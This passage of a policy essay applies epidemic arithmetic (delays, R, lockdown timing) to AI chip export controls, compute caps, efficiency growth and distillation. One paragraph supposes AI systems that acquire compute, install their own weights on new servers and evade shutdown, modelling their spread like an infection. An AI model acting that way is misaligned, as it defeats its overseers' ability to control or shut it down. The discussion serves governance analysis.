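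The hardest problem is that people also changed their behaviour voluntarily. In the countries that Bendavid and colleagues studied, people walked, drove and visited businesses much less in the days or weeks before the strict orders began, probably in part because of government advice. *Early social distancing policies in Europe, changes in mobility & COVID-19 case trajectories* compared compulsory and voluntary measures in 27 European countries. Compulsory stay-at-home orders were associated with a 16.7% fall in movement outside the home (interval 9.7 to 23.7%), and non-compulsory ones with an 8.4% fall (1.8 to 14.9%). This suggests that compulsion roughly doubled the response, although the intervals overlap. It also gives legal orders a larger role than Goolsbee and Syverson did, but their comparison of neighbouring American counties deserves more weight here because countries differ in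 many more ways than neighbouring counties do.

Voluntary caution also affects what would have happened without orders. Lim, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Why Similar Policies Resulted In Different COVID-19 Outcomes*, used data from more than 100 countries in a model in which people respond to perceived risk. Deaths per head varied more than a hundredfold between countries in the first two years, and policy strictness, national income and population age explained only a small part of this. If people protect themselves when deaths rise and relax when deaths fall, an epidemic without orders would slow down and speed up again, so orders would prevent fewer deaths than a model of uncontrolled spread implies. Orders could still keep R below 1 after people had stopped being afraid, which voluntary caution alone is unlikely to do.

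### Early and late action

In principle, if a measure brings R down to the same level whenever it starts, starting it one doubling time earlier halves the number of infections at every later stage. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry applied this reasoning in its November 2025 report. On 16 March 2020, the government had advised people to avoid unnecessary contact, and on 23 March it ordered them to stay at home. The Inquiry concluded that a lockdown one week earlier would have reduced deaths in England's first wave by 48%, or about 23,000. It added that earlier, milder measures might have made the lockdown shorter or even unnecessary.

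A 48% reduction in deaths implies that infections almost doubled during that week. The main dispute is whether they did. An earlier model of the English epidemic by Knock, Whittles and colleagues (2021) gave a very similar result, estimating that a lockdown one week earlier would have reduced first-wave deaths from 48,600 to 25,600 (uncertainty range 15,900 to 38,400). Their model allowed the trend in transmission to change only on selected dates, which they chose mainly to match government decisions.

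The statisticians Simon Wood and Ernst Wit rebuilt this model in *Was R < 1 before the English lockdowns?* (2021) and let transmission vary more freely over time. They also changed two of the assumed delays, including the time between infection and first symptoms, to match the research that Knock and colleagues had cited. In their version, R had probably fallen below 1 some days before 23 March. In that case, that week's delay caused fewer deaths than the Inquiry estimated. Wood and Wit claim only that the lockdown probably did not bring R below 1, not that it had no effect. They also say the model cannot show how many people an earlier lockdown would have saved. Their dates are uncertain too, because any reconstruction from later deaths and hospital admissions blurs when infections began to fall.

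The Inquiry's figure also covers only the first wave. People who escaped infection in the spring could still catch the virus in the autumn, before vaccines were available. An earlier lockdown would probably still have saved lives overall, because doctors had learned to treat the disease better by then, but the net number saved may not have been 23,000.

Records from other epidemics give some support to early action. *Lessons from past pandemics* (Juneau, Pueyo and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 62 studies, including one of American cities during the 1918 influenza pandemic. In that study, cities that were quicker to close schools, ban gatherings or isolate the sick reached their peak death rate later, and the correlation was strong (0.74 in absolute value). They also had fewer deaths in total, but that correlation was weaker (0.37). Part of this weaker correlation may have other causes, because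 influenza reached some cities later, which gave them more warning.

Patel and Bendavid had expected to find that stay-at-home orders issued in the spring of 2020 prevented more deaths than later ones, but they did not find this. The result is weaker evidence against early action than it seems, because many places that issued orders that spring already had large outbreaks. An order issued early in the pandemic could therefore still come late in the local epidemic.

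Delay affects targeted measures even more than broad ones. In one simulation that Juneau and colleagues describe, tracing and isolating contacts had a better than even chance of controlling an outbreak that began with five cases, even when the tracers missed many contacts. With 40 initial cases, success was much less likely. A government that waits may therefore be left with only the more expensive option. By one estimate, preventing a death from the 2009 influenza cost $2,260 with contact tracing and $9.86 million with school closures. The gap would be smaller for a deadlier disease, because each closure would prevent more deaths.

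### Which broad measures were weak

Strict measures taken together can achieve a lot even once a disease is established. Brauner and colleagues' estimate of a 77% reduction may include some effect from voluntary caution, but even a much smaller reduction would have slowed the epidemic sharply. Limits on gatherings and the closure of schools and universities probably accounted for much of the reduction. *Estimating the impact of school closures on the COVID-19 dynamics*, a modelling study of 74 countries, found that closing schools probably lowered the peak pressure on hospitals in 72 of them. The benefit was often greatest in the earliest stages, but in some settings the closures may have made later outcomes worse.

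Wibbens, Koo and McGahan (2020) studied 40 countries and American states in *Which COVID policies are most effective?*. They found that milder packages of widely used measures, such as cancelling public events, limiting gatherings to 100 people and advising people to stay at home, slowed the virus but did not contain it, except in a few places where people complied unusually well.

The claim is more accurate for the last and most restrictive steps. Adding a stay-at-home order to existing closures reduced R modestly further, and closing most nonessential businesses reduced R by 27%, compared with 18% for closing only the high-risk ones. Both measures restricted many more people for a fairly small further reduction. They can still be worthwhile when R is just above 1, or when hospitals are nearly full and infections must fall quickly.

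It is less clear whether strict policies saved many lives over the whole pandemic. Hale, Angrist and Hale found, across 113 countries, that a rise of 10 points on a 100-point index of strictness was associated with average daily deaths about 6 percentage points lower. But the political scientists Macedo and Lee cite a European study that found no relation between strictness and excess deaths, meaning deaths above the number expected from earlier years. National comparisons like these don't separate the effect of a policy from the reasons for adopting it or from how willingly people followed it. A measure that reduces transmission for two months can also have much less effect on deaths over two years, if most of the people it protected catch the virus later. The detailed estimates for separate measures come almost entirely from the first half of 2020, when the restrictions were new and few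 people had any immunity, so they are a poor guide to what the same orders achieved in later waves.

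## Applying the epidemic arithmetic to compute, and where the comparison fails

The formula for the delay from a travel ban rests on exponential growth, and a country's stock of AI chips also grows roughly exponentially. Suppose the stock would grow by a factor g each year, and a restriction removes a share r for good, so that at every later date the country has (1 − r) times the compute it would otherwise have had. The country then reaches any given level of compute later by

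delay = ln(1/(1 − r)) / ln(g) years.

This is the logarithmic relation that Bajardi and colleagues used for influenza, with τ equal to 1/ln(g) years. No published study appears to have tested whether chip limits behave like travel bans. The comparison rests on the two processes having a similar structure, and it holds only to the extent that they do.

### How much time a lost share of compute is worth

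This example uses g = 2.5. Epoch AI found in October 2026 that the computing power of the AI chips sold worldwide each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found a similar rate for the largest single installations, which doubled every nine months. One country's stock may grow faster or slower than this. At g = 2.5, a country that loses a third of its compute reaches any given level ln(1.5)/ln(2.5) = 0.44 years later, or about 5 months. The delay is shorter if the stock grows faster. At 3.3-fold a year, which is Epoch AI's estimate for the whole world since 2022, it is about 4 months.

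A developer with fewer chips still benefits from better methods. Algorithmic efficiency is the capability that a unit of compute yields, and multiplying it by physical compute gives effective compute. If physical compute grows 2.5-fold each year and efficiency triples, effective compute grows 2.5 × 3 = 7.5-fold, and the delay becomes ln(1/(1 − r)) / ln(7.5) years.

| Share of compute removed for good | Delay in reaching a level of physical compute | Delay in reaching a level of effective compute |
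|---|---|---|
| One third | 5.3 months | 2.4 months |
| Half | 9.1 months | 4.1 months |
| 90% | 30 months | 14 months |
| 99% | 60 months | 27 months |

The right-hand column matters more to a government that wants to postpone a capability, and its values depend heavily on the assumed rate of efficiency growth. In *The Closing Window*, Peter Barnett (2026) cites estimates from 3-fold to 60-fold a year. At 60-fold, removing 90% of a country's compute would delay the capability by less than 6 months.

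Even so, the same proportional cut gains far more time with chips than with a virus. A 90% cut in travel would have delayed the 2009 influenza by about two weeks because infections were doubling in under four days, whereas the number of chips takes months to double.

The formula also assumes that a restriction removes a fixed share of compute from the start, and few restrictions do. A ban on new sales leaves the installed chips running, so the shortfall begins at zero. If a restriction blocks a third of all new purchases, a country whose stock would have grown 2.5-fold a year is 20% short after one year and 28% short after two. Its delay in physical compute is about 3 months after the first year and a little over 4 after the second, and it later approaches 5. If a third of the installed chips were confiscated and normal purchases were then allowed, the delay would start at 5 months and shrink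 to about 2 within a year, as new chips came to outnumber the lost ones.

### Slower growth and fixed ceilings

In the calculations so far, the restricted country's compute keeps growing at the old rate from a lower level, so the lag stays constant. A restriction can also slow or stop that growth, and the lag then widens. The table below compares these cases, assuming efficiency triples each year.

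| Restriction | Delay to a level otherwise one year away | Delay to a level otherwise three years away |
|---|---|---|
| Half of compute removed, growth unchanged | 4 months | 4 months |
| Growth slowed, so that compute doubles every 18 months instead of every 9 | 4 months | 11 months |
| Compute fixed at its present level | 10 months | 30 months |

A rule that lets a country buy as many chips as it likes, but only of today's quality, could slow the growth of compute. In *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, the growth of the largest installations splits evenly into a 1.6-fold yearly rise in the number of chips and a 1.6-fold yearly rise in the performance of each. Freezing performance would leave only the growth in numbers, and compute would double about every 18 months. Buyers could offset some of this by ordering more chips, but they would need more money and electricity. During the first year,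 the rule would reduce compute no more than a one-off loss of half would, but after three years it would leave less than half as much compute as the one-off loss. In the simulations of COVID-19 in China, the effect of reducing transmission compounded in the same way, while the effect of cutting travel did not.

The table probably understates the effect of slower growth if research on efficiency itself needs chips. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) assumes that better algorithms come from experiments and that the supply of compute limits how many experiments researchers can run. It measures progress by time horizon, the length of task that an AI system can complete with a given reliability, expressed as the time a skilled person would need. In its model, halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the time horizon, so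 a level that would otherwise be three years away takes six.

Whitfill and colleagues applied this to OpenAI's own spending forecasts, under which the growth of its compute slows from about 2028. Systems that complete month-long tasks half the time would arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. For systems that succeed 80% of the time, the delay was seven years. As a check, they compared models of different sizes within two families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, and found that time horizon rose with training compute at a similar rate in each, though they accept that two families are not decisive. They also assumed that time horizons double every seven months. METR, which measures time horizons, reported in *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) that the doubling time since 2024 had been only 89 days. Unless growth in the leading developers' research compute sped up as much, something besides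 compute was driving progress, and the strict proportionality in the model is too simple.

Under a fixed ceiling, all further progress has to come from efficiency, so it matters even more whether efficiency research needs much compute. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) lists 36 improvements in training methods used in two open-weight models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimates the hardware used to develop each one from the paper that introduced it. About half would still have been possible under a ceiling of eight H100 chips, or one server.

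This suggests that a ceiling would slow efficiency gains much less than Whitfill and colleagues' model implies, but gaps in the evidence could make the slowdown larger or smaller. Published papers leave out failed experiments and often the later tests at large scale, so the improvements took more compute to develop than the papers report. But the researchers had no reason to save compute, and under a ceiling they would probably have run smaller experiments and looked for methods that need less of it. A fixed ceiling would also restrict research more each year. The hardware used to develop these improvements roughly doubled annually, and if that continued, the typical improvement in 2028 would need about 1,000 H100s.

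If the ceiling applies to only one country, researchers there can still read what others publish and keep many of the gains from other people's experiments, so a steady tripling of efficiency is a reasonable assumption for them. A worldwide ceiling would remove that outside source of ideas, and progress would depend much more on what researchers could discover with the chips they had.

In all these cases, a lag in compute causes a lag in capability only while more compute still improves the results. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) point out in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* that many tasks have a ceiling on useful performance. Programs that read handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, and since then even a thousand times more compute could add almost nothing. Once the leaders reach such a ceiling, falling costs let everyone else catch up,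 and a restriction that keeps a country months behind in compute may not keep it behind in that task.

### Weights copy freely and chips do not

Model weights and published methods, like a virus, can be copied without using up the original. Restrictions on such information have a poor record. Sastry and colleagues give the example of the American government's failed attempt in the 1970s to restrict access to RSA, an encryption algorithm. The weights of the leading open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive.

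Model weights spread more easily than a virus in one respect, because one intact copy is enough to supply everyone, whereas most travellers infected with COVID-19 did not start a lasting outbreak. Keeping a model out of a country after its release would therefore require blocking every copy from entering.

Unlike infections, smuggled chips do not multiply. If smugglers bring in 5% of the chips that a country would otherwise have bought, the country gains only 5% of the compute, and it cannot use the same computing power for two jobs at once. A handful of companies also supply nearly all AI chips. Epoch AI attributes more than 60% of the world's AI computing capacity to Nvidia's chips and much of the rest to Google's and Amazon's. An epidemic has no comparable point of control, since every infected person produces more of the virus. A chip restriction can therefore work even with a leakage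 rate that would make a travel ban fail.

Export controls on chips resemble vaccination more than a border closure. Vaccination reduces the number of people who can catch a disease, and a shortage of chips reduces how many developers can train a model or how many copies they can run. Customs officers enforce the controls at a border, but papers and weights still cross it freely. Reducing the number of potential hosts can affect an epidemic that is already established, which closing a border hardly does, and this is a point in favour of late restrictions on compute. However, broad restrictions share a drawback with stay-at-home orders, which is that most of the activity they prevent would have been harmless.

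In *Agreements Have a Clock*, the economist Gan (2026) models a country that trails the leader by six months and advances in two ways. It does its own research, which needs compute, and it absorbs methods from the leader, which in the model does not. With Gan's numbers, 81% of its initial progress comes from the leader. The speed of its own research is proportional to the square root of its compute, so halving its chips would slow that research by 29% and, at first, its overall progress by about 5%.

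Absorbing methods helps the follower less as the gap narrows, because fewer remain to absorb. If the leader stopped, the follower would need 12 months to make up its six-month lag. With as much compute as the leader, it would need only 4.4 months. So in this model, a chip shortage has little effect on a country far behind and a much larger effect on one that has nearly caught up. Gan chose the numbers to illustrate a scenario, not as estimates, so they cannot show how large the effect is in practice. But the delay formula will still overstate the delay wherever a country can copy, because it treats the country's progress as if it depended only on its own compute.

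Writers on AI policy more often compare chips with nuclear material. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) proposes treating advanced chips like enriched uranium, on the grounds that the amount of compute largely determines what a model can do, much as the amount of fissile material affects the force of a bomb. Because chips are scarce, uranium is a better match for them than a virus. But anyone with the weights of a trained model can copy it without repeating the training, which is impossible with a bomb. *Towards Responsible Governing AI Proliferation* (2024) also starts from the nuclear bomb but concludes that AI would spread more gradually and involve vastly more people than a secret national weapons programme. For a late restriction, the uranium comparison describes how well chips can be controlled, and the epidemic comparison describes how the models people have already built with them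 spread.

### Developers adapt on purpose

A virus can adapt to an obstacle only by evolving, whereas developers and governments can read the regulations and change their plans. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* describes a count of Chinese compute that had to include ordinary shipments, smuggled chips, domestically made chips and rented capacity in Western data centres. In the delay formula, each of these sources lowers r. If a restriction at first removes half of a country's compute and new sources reduce the loss to 20%, the delay in physical compute falls from 9 months to 3.

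How much lost compute a country can replace depends on where it gets the replacement. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) reports that the production capacity of Chinese companies such as Huawei was 5.3% of Nvidia's in 2025, and cites a forecast of 2.2% for 2027 as Nvidia expands faster. Domestic production on that scale would replace very little of a large loss. Renting chips abroad was easier, as the export controls did not prevent it when the paper appeared in January 2026. The paper nevertheless predicts that any gap in performance will be short-lived, because export controls have rarely stopped a technology from spreading in the long run. Its production figures give less reason to expect this soon, since a country can close the gap in chip quality and still be unable to make enough chips.

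A restricted country can also reallocate its remaining chips. If its most advanced developer uses a fifth of the national stock and the country loses a third of that stock, the government could take the whole loss from other users and leave the developer's training run untouched. Epoch AI notes that much of the world's AI compute lies outside the leading laboratories, so in many places there is compute to reallocate.

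A single company has some of the same freedom. In Gan's model, a laboratory at full speed spends 50% of its compute on making its models more capable, 5% on safety research and 45% on serving customers. If it lost a third of its chips, it could keep both kinds of research at full strength by cutting its service to customers by about three quarters. That would be very expensive, and a company that depends on its customers' payments could not keep it up for long, but a state programme might. The delay to the most advanced model can therefore be much shorter than the loss of national compute suggests, because other users lose compute instead.

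Barnett warns in *The Closing Window* that states expecting a global ban might stockpile compute, much as travellers may hurry to arrive before a border closes. Exponential growth limits the value of a stockpile. If purchases would have grown 2.5-fold a year without the ban, a reserve equal to this year's purchases would equal 40% of next year's and 16% of the following year's. Stockpiled chips also age, while buyers elsewhere get newer ones. A long warning period can still weaken a temporary restriction, because the reserve may last for much of the time the restriction is in force.

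The effect of a compute restriction is harder to predict than that of a travel ban because people deliberately adapt to the restriction. Epidemiologists can estimate how fast a virus spreads and reasonably assume that closing an airport will not change that rate. Adaptation to a chip restriction can change g or r, so estimates from the years before the restriction are not reliable afterward.

### A capability does not die out

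A disease eventually disappears if R stays below 1 and there are no new arrivals, but knowledge doesn't disappear in the same way. A method that nobody has used for five years still works, and so do weights that have sat on a disk. Barnett rates both algorithmic progress and the release of a dangerous model as almost impossible to reverse for a government that wanted to restrain AI. Even a developer that wanted to destroy a model could not prove it had done so, because training runs save many copies across many machines and there is no reliable way to verify that all of them are gone.

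A shortage of chips is also unlikely to end the use of a released model. Barnett points out that a leading model may take 10,000 or more chips to train but only a few to run. Suppose an organisation owns 10,000 chips and a released model runs on eight. Removing 90% of the chips would still leave enough to run 125 copies. To stop the organisation from running even one copy, a government would have to remove more than 99.9% of them. The delay formula does not help here because the organisation already has far more compute than it needs.

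R would apply most literally to a system that copied itself. Some researchers expect that future AI systems could obtain computing power, install their own weights on new servers and evade attempts to shut them down. R would then be the average number of new installations that each installation makes before someone removes it. Scarce or well-guarded chips would lower that number, and if it fell below 1, the system would stop spreading. A government would still have to find the last stored copies, and the relevant machines would include those at every small computing site that could run the model, as well as those in large data centres.

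Large-scale use may also have a threshold of this sort, because chips fail or become too costly to run, and the stock shrinks if owners retire chips faster than they can replace them. But the decline would start slowly. If the stock has been growing 2.5-fold a year, about 60% of the chips are less than a year old when sales stop, with years of use left.

Better software would also counteract the decline. If the compute needed for each answer fell by a third every year, the stock would have to shrink by more than a third every year for the number of answers to fall. A nearly complete ban on new chips might eventually achieve that, but removing a fixed share of a growing supply would not. The reduction would also last only as long as the ban, because the owners of a stored model could return to large-scale use as soon as they could buy chips again. A country that has eliminated a disease, by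 contrast, stays free of it until an infected person arrives.

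## Developing the capability anew with less compute

A developer who wants to reproduce a known capability needs less compute than the first developer did, and the amount keeps falling. Pilz and colleagues give the example of training a program to classify the photographs in ImageNet, a standard image recognition test, with 93% accuracy. This cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 by 2021.

Cheaper hardware explains part of this. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that a dollar buys about 1.3 times as much computing each year. The rest comes from better methods and data, which reduce the number of operations needed for a given result. These are the greater problem for a limit on compute, because they let developers achieve more under a cap counted in operations, while cheaper chips do not. If efficiency triples each year, a model that took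 10,000 H100 chips to train in 2022 would have taken about 1,000 in 2024.

### The access effect and the performance effect

Pilz and colleagues distinguish two effects of rising efficiency. More developers can afford to train a model of a given ability (the access effect), and a developer with a given budget can train a better model than before (the performance effect).

Suppose a capability takes 10^25 operations to develop today, and three developers have enough compute for training runs of 10^25, 10^24 and 10^23 operations. If the requirement falls 3-fold a year, the middle developer reaches the capability after about 2.1 years and the smallest after about 4.2. The largest developer benefits from the same improvements. When the middle developer reaches the capability, the largest can use 10^25 operations to train a model that would have taken 10^26 at the start. When the smallest reaches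 it, the largest can train one that would have taken 10^27.

This example uses Pilz and colleagues' simplest assumptions, under which budgets stay constant and everyone gets each improvement at once. In practice, the leading developers have had a larger advantage than these assumptions imply because their budgets have grown. Training GPT-3 cost OpenAI about $4.6 million in 2020, and GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) estimates that the compute used in the largest training runs has grown about 4-fold a year over the past decade, and that effective compute, which also accounts for better methods, has grown about 10-fold a year.

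Leading AI developers have also become more secretive. OpenAI described the design and training data of GPT-2 in 2019 but disclosed almost nothing comparable about GPT-4 in 2023, so other developers have to wait for leaks, hire people who know the methods, or rediscover them.

### Estimates of efficiency growth

The standard estimate is that the compute needed to reach a given level of language ability falls about 3-fold a year, though Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives this estimate a 95% interval of 1.5-fold to 64-fold. The estimate is based on models released between 2012 and 2023 and covers only pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text. It leaves out post-training, the later stages in which developers teach the model to follow instructions or reason step by step.

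Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, arrived at 6-fold. They first combined the results of 179 models on 38 tests into a single scale of ability, C. They then assumed that

C = k × ln(F) + b,

where F is the number of training operations, k measures how much ability rises with compute, and b stands for the quality of the methods and data. If b rises by Δb in a year, the compute needed for the same ability falls by a factor of e^(Δb/k). To find k, the group used three families of Meta's Llama models, since models in one family share the same methods and differ mainly in size. The average k was 0.168, and b rose by 0.297 a year among the leading models, so the factor is e^1.77, or about 6.

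The weak point of this estimate is k, which depends on just 12 models. The estimated improvement is 4-fold using only the Llama 2 family and 20-fold using only Llama 3.1. Including the statistical uncertainty within each family widens the range to between 1-fold (no improvement) and 50-fold.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) reports much higher figures. Its author, Aaron Scher, is a researcher at the institute, where Barnett also works. He measured how quickly the training compute needed to match a level of ability falls after somebody first reaches it. For each score on an index of ten tests, he fitted a trend line to the models that reached the score with less training compute than any earlier model had. The median fall was 16-fold a year. An average across scores, weighted by his own judgement, was about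 60-fold a year.

Two models from Alibaba make such rates easier to believe. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out about seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B, scored higher, and took roughly a tenth of the compute to train, which is equivalent to a 40-fold reduction per year. However, Scher notes that the newer model takes more compute to run because it writes out much more reasoning before it answers. Some of the compute saved in training is therefore used at inference, where a shortage of chips still matters.

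A critic on the forum LessWrong objected that developers tune later models to the tests, and that the results depended heavily on models such as Grok 3, which xAI had trained with enormous compute to make up for inefficient methods. When Scher removed Grok 3 and another very large model, the average dropped to 44-fold and the median stayed at 16-fold. The critic agreed that 3-fold was too low an estimate for catching up, and expected the compute needed for one particular score to fall about 13-fold over the next year.

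The estimates differ partly because they measure different things. Ho and colleagues excluded models known to have learned from a stronger model's outputs, because they wanted to isolate the contribution of better methods. Scher included these models because a developer trying to catch up can use such outputs. His figures are therefore more relevant to a late restriction, but his method is also more easily distorted, with estimates for single scores ranging from 2-fold to 30,000-fold a year.

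Comparing models from different developers adds another error, as Parker Whitfill explains in *Selection bias in observational estimates of algorithmic progress*. The estimate of efficiency growth comes out too low if the developers with the best methods also use the most compute, because part of what their methods achieved is attributed to compute, and too high if the best methods belong to developers with little compute. Epoch AI's best guess, including post-training, is that efficiency grows 10-fold a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2-fold and 50-fold.

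Past rates may also be a poor guide to how much compute is needed to reproduce a recent model. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compared old and new training methods experimentally. It attributed 72% of the gain in efficiency, measured on a logarithmic scale, to replacing an older type of network, the LSTM, with the transformer, which nearly all language models now use. The advantage of modern transformers grows with the size of the training run. They needed about 6 times less compute than LSTMs in runs of 10^15 operations and 26 times less at 3 × 10^16. Extrapolated to 10^23, the saving exceeds 20,000-fold, but a run of that size is more than a million times larger than any of the LSTM experiments.

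A developer who wants to match GPT-4 cannot make this saving again, because GPT-4 was already a transformer. Epoch AI thinks that better data, including carefully filtered text and text generated by other models, may account for most further savings. That would explain why abilities kept improving over a recent year in which training compute grew little.

### How long a cap keeps out a known capability

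*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a treaty that would ban training runs above 10^24 operations. Training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 operations, 20 times the limit. If the compute needed to train an equally capable model falls by a factor of g each year, it will reach the limit after ln(20)/ln(g) years.

| Basis of the estimate | Yearly fall in the compute needed | Years until the model fits |
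|---|---|---|
| Pre-training only, models of 2012–2023 | 3-fold | 2.7 |
| Ho and colleagues | 6-fold | 1.7 |
| Epoch AI's best guess | 10-fold | 1.3 |
| Scher's median | 16-fold | 1.1 |
| Scher's weighted average | 60-fold | 0.7 |

GPT-4 provides a rough check on the table. In Scher's data, it was the first model to score above 20 on the index, in March 2023, and the compute needed for that score then fell 8.6-fold a year until mid-2025. On that trend, a model with GPT-4's score would have fitted under the limit after about 1.4 years, in the summer of 2024. The trend comes from only eight models, but it falls well inside the table's range.

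A government could lower the limit as efficiency improves. If efficiency improves 3-fold a year, a limit that starts at 10^24 FLOP would have to fall to 10^22 after 4.2 years to keep developers from reaching the same capability. Sixteen H100s, which fit in two servers, can complete a run of that size in about a week, according to the treaty proposal. Inspectors would then have to monitor installations that small, which are far more numerous and easier to hide than the data centres that train today's largest models.

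### Distillation and fine-tuning

These calculations mostly concern developers who train a model from scratch. Once a stronger model exists, a developer can also use distillation, training a new model on the stronger one's outputs. Epoch AI cites DistilBERT, a compressed version of Google's early language model BERT, which kept 97% of BERT's performance and took about 3% of its training compute. If the same proportion held for a model that took 2 × 10^25 operations, a distilled copy would take 6 × 10^23 and would fit under the treaty's limit as soon as the original appeared.

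That proportion comes from one small model of an earlier generation, so it shows what distillation can do in a favourable case, not what it usually does. The amount of distillation behind current models is hard to establish because, as Scher notes, public information does not reveal whether the developers of many models used it. Estimates of a model's training compute also normally leave out the compute used to train the stronger model it was distilled from. Some of the fastest measured gains in efficiency may therefore reflect distilling a model that somebody else paid to train.

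Distillation helps followers much more than leaders. As Epoch AI points out, it reduces the compute needed to reach a given level of ability but does not raise the highest level that the largest available training run can reach. It also requires access to the stronger model. The owner of a closed model can refuse customers or close their accounts, and Anthropic reportedly cut off OpenAI employees' access to its Claude models. When the weights are public, nobody can cut off a developer's access, and the developer can generate as many outputs as its own chips allow.

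Fine-tuning an open-weight model also takes little compute, because the developer starts from finished weights and skips pre-training. Epoch AI cites an estimate by Tom Davidson and colleagues that individual post-training techniques usually improved a model as much as 5 to 30 times more training compute would have. Early training in step-by-step reasoning improved results on science and mathematics tests as much as roughly 10 times more compute would have.

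The proposed treaty addresses this with a separate limit of 10^23 operations for post-training existing models. By the proposal's count, between 50 and 100 models had exceeded 10^24 operations by mid-2025, many of them with public weights. According to the proposal, governments cannot stop people from using these models but could prevent large modifications. At the rate given earlier, sixteen H100s would reach the limit in about ten weeks. Lighter fine-tuning would remain legal, and most of it would be too small to detect. The limit would mainly restrict developers who wanted to improve an open model using the most compute-intensive methods. Some leading models, including Grok 4, already use a lot of compute in post-training.

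### Does a limit on compute slow efficiency research?

A cap would last longer if it also slowed the discovery of better methods. The most direct evidence comes from *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett's study of 36 improvements in training methods. Barnett estimated the hardware and the total operations used in the experiments behind each improvement.

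A limit equal to the training compute of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, would have excluded only about half of the 36, roughly as many as the limit of eight H100s. Barnett concludes that caps alone are unlikely to slow the discovery of better methods dramatically. He adds that American chip controls are unlikely to slow it in rival countries, which probably have enough hardware for this kind of research.

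A cap on the number of chips would have prevented some research that a cap on operations would have allowed. Nine of the 36 improvements used a negligible number of operations, mostly because they were faster ways of doing the same calculation, so researchers did not have to train a whole model to find out whether it would still learn. But some of these methods divide work among many chips, and researchers needed a large cluster to test them. One used hardware equivalent to about 480 H100s for short tests.

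Barnett's count treats all improvements as equally valuable, but some matter more than others. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* found that the transformer was the most important. The original transformer took about 4 × 10^19 operations on a single machine with less than a tenth of the speed of one H100, so even a very strict cap would have allowed it. Most of the remaining gain in that analysis came from the "Chinchilla" research, which showed how to divide compute between a larger model and more training data. Those experiments took about 10^23 operations, far more than a GPT-2-sized budget would have allowed, because finding out how models behave at large scale requires training fairly large ones.

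Such research is also taking more compute over time. The number of operations used to develop improvements that needed training runs grew about 2.5-fold a year. If this continued, a typical one of these improvements would take 10^24 operations in 2028, the most that the proposed treaty would allow for a single training run. The study covers only pre-training and openly described models, so it cannot show whether the secret methods of leading companies took more compute to develop.

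People who train the largest models have reason to think that the original developers needed large experiments. Alex Paino, who helped pre-train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, has said that many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale." The reverse can happen too. Training GPT-2 to reason step by step would probably have been useless, so researchers limited to models of that size might have dismissed the idea. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), a theoretical analysis of how AI research could speed itself up, treats experimental compute as a possible bottleneck and notes that laboratories often devote a large part of their compute to experiments. They probably wouldn't do this if they could learn as much from small experiments.

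*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) used data on four leading AI companies from 2014 to 2024 to estimate how easily extra research effort can replace missing compute, a measure called the elasticity of substitution. In the version of the model that accounts for the growing size of the most advanced experiments, the elasticity was close to zero, which would mean that extra effort can replace almost no compute. But this result depends heavily on the assumption that researchers need experiments that large. If they can predict large-scale results from small experiments, they need much less compute.

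Whitfill and colleagues get a similar result when they include human researchers in their model, in which slower growth in compute also slows the discovery of better methods. Halving the growth of compute would then reduce the growth in the length of tasks that AI systems can complete by about 45%, instead of the 50% in the main version. Here too, the dependence on experiments is an assumption of the model, so the 45% is not evidence for it.

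These findings are easier to reconcile if devising a method takes little compute but confirming that it works at full scale takes a lot. A follower can avoid much of that testing when a leader has published the method or released a model that uses it. Of the 17 improvements that Barnett listed for DeepSeek-V3, 12 came from outside DeepSeek. Restricting one follower's compute would therefore do little to slow its progress toward existing capabilities, because others would continue to run the large experiments.

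Barnett argues in *The Closing Window* that a government wanting to hold back AI for more than a few months would probably also have to restrict some research directly. He suggests that inspectors could track researchers and interview them about their work. Relatively few people can advance the most capable models, so a secret state programme that recruited many of them might attract attention. But researchers could move to countries that refuse inspections, and rules for human researchers would be of little use if AI systems could do the research.

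### Which developers a late limit still restricts

Suppose a developer is limited to 10^24 operations per run, while the largest run elsewhere starts at 2 × 10^25 operations and quadruples each year, and that efficiency triples each year for both.

| Years after the limit | Restricted developer's effective compute, at initial efficiency | Largest run elsewhere, as a multiple of the limit |
|---|---|---|
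| 0 | 1 × 10^24 | 20 |
| 1 | 3 × 10^24 | 80 |
| 2 | 9 × 10^24 | 320 |
| 3 | 2.7 × 10^25 | 1,280 |

By the end of the third year, the restricted developer can train a model better than the best one that existed when the limit began. But the largest training run now uses 1,280 times as much compute as the developer is allowed, up from 20 times. The limit therefore no longer keeps the developer from the original capability, but it makes competing with the leaders much harder than it was at the start. If the leaders kept their methods secret, the restricted developer's efficiency would grow more slowly, and the developer would take longer to reach the original capability. If compute elsewhere grew less than 4-fold a year, the gap would widen more slowly.

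Restricting compute affects a developer seeking last year's capability most in the first months, before the compute requirement has fallen far and before there is a comparable open-weight model to distil or fine-tune. Even then, the delay may be short. If the developer's compute would otherwise have stayed constant, halving it causes a delay of about 7.6 months when efficiency grows 3-fold a year, and only 2 months when efficiency grows 60-fold. Small groups that could never have afforded a run near the limit are already restricted by their budgets, so a cap on large training runs does not restrict them further.

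## Running a model that has already spread

Anyone who downloads a finished model needs only enough compute to run it. The amount depends on the model's size, the length of the text it processes and, above all, how many people or agents use it at once.

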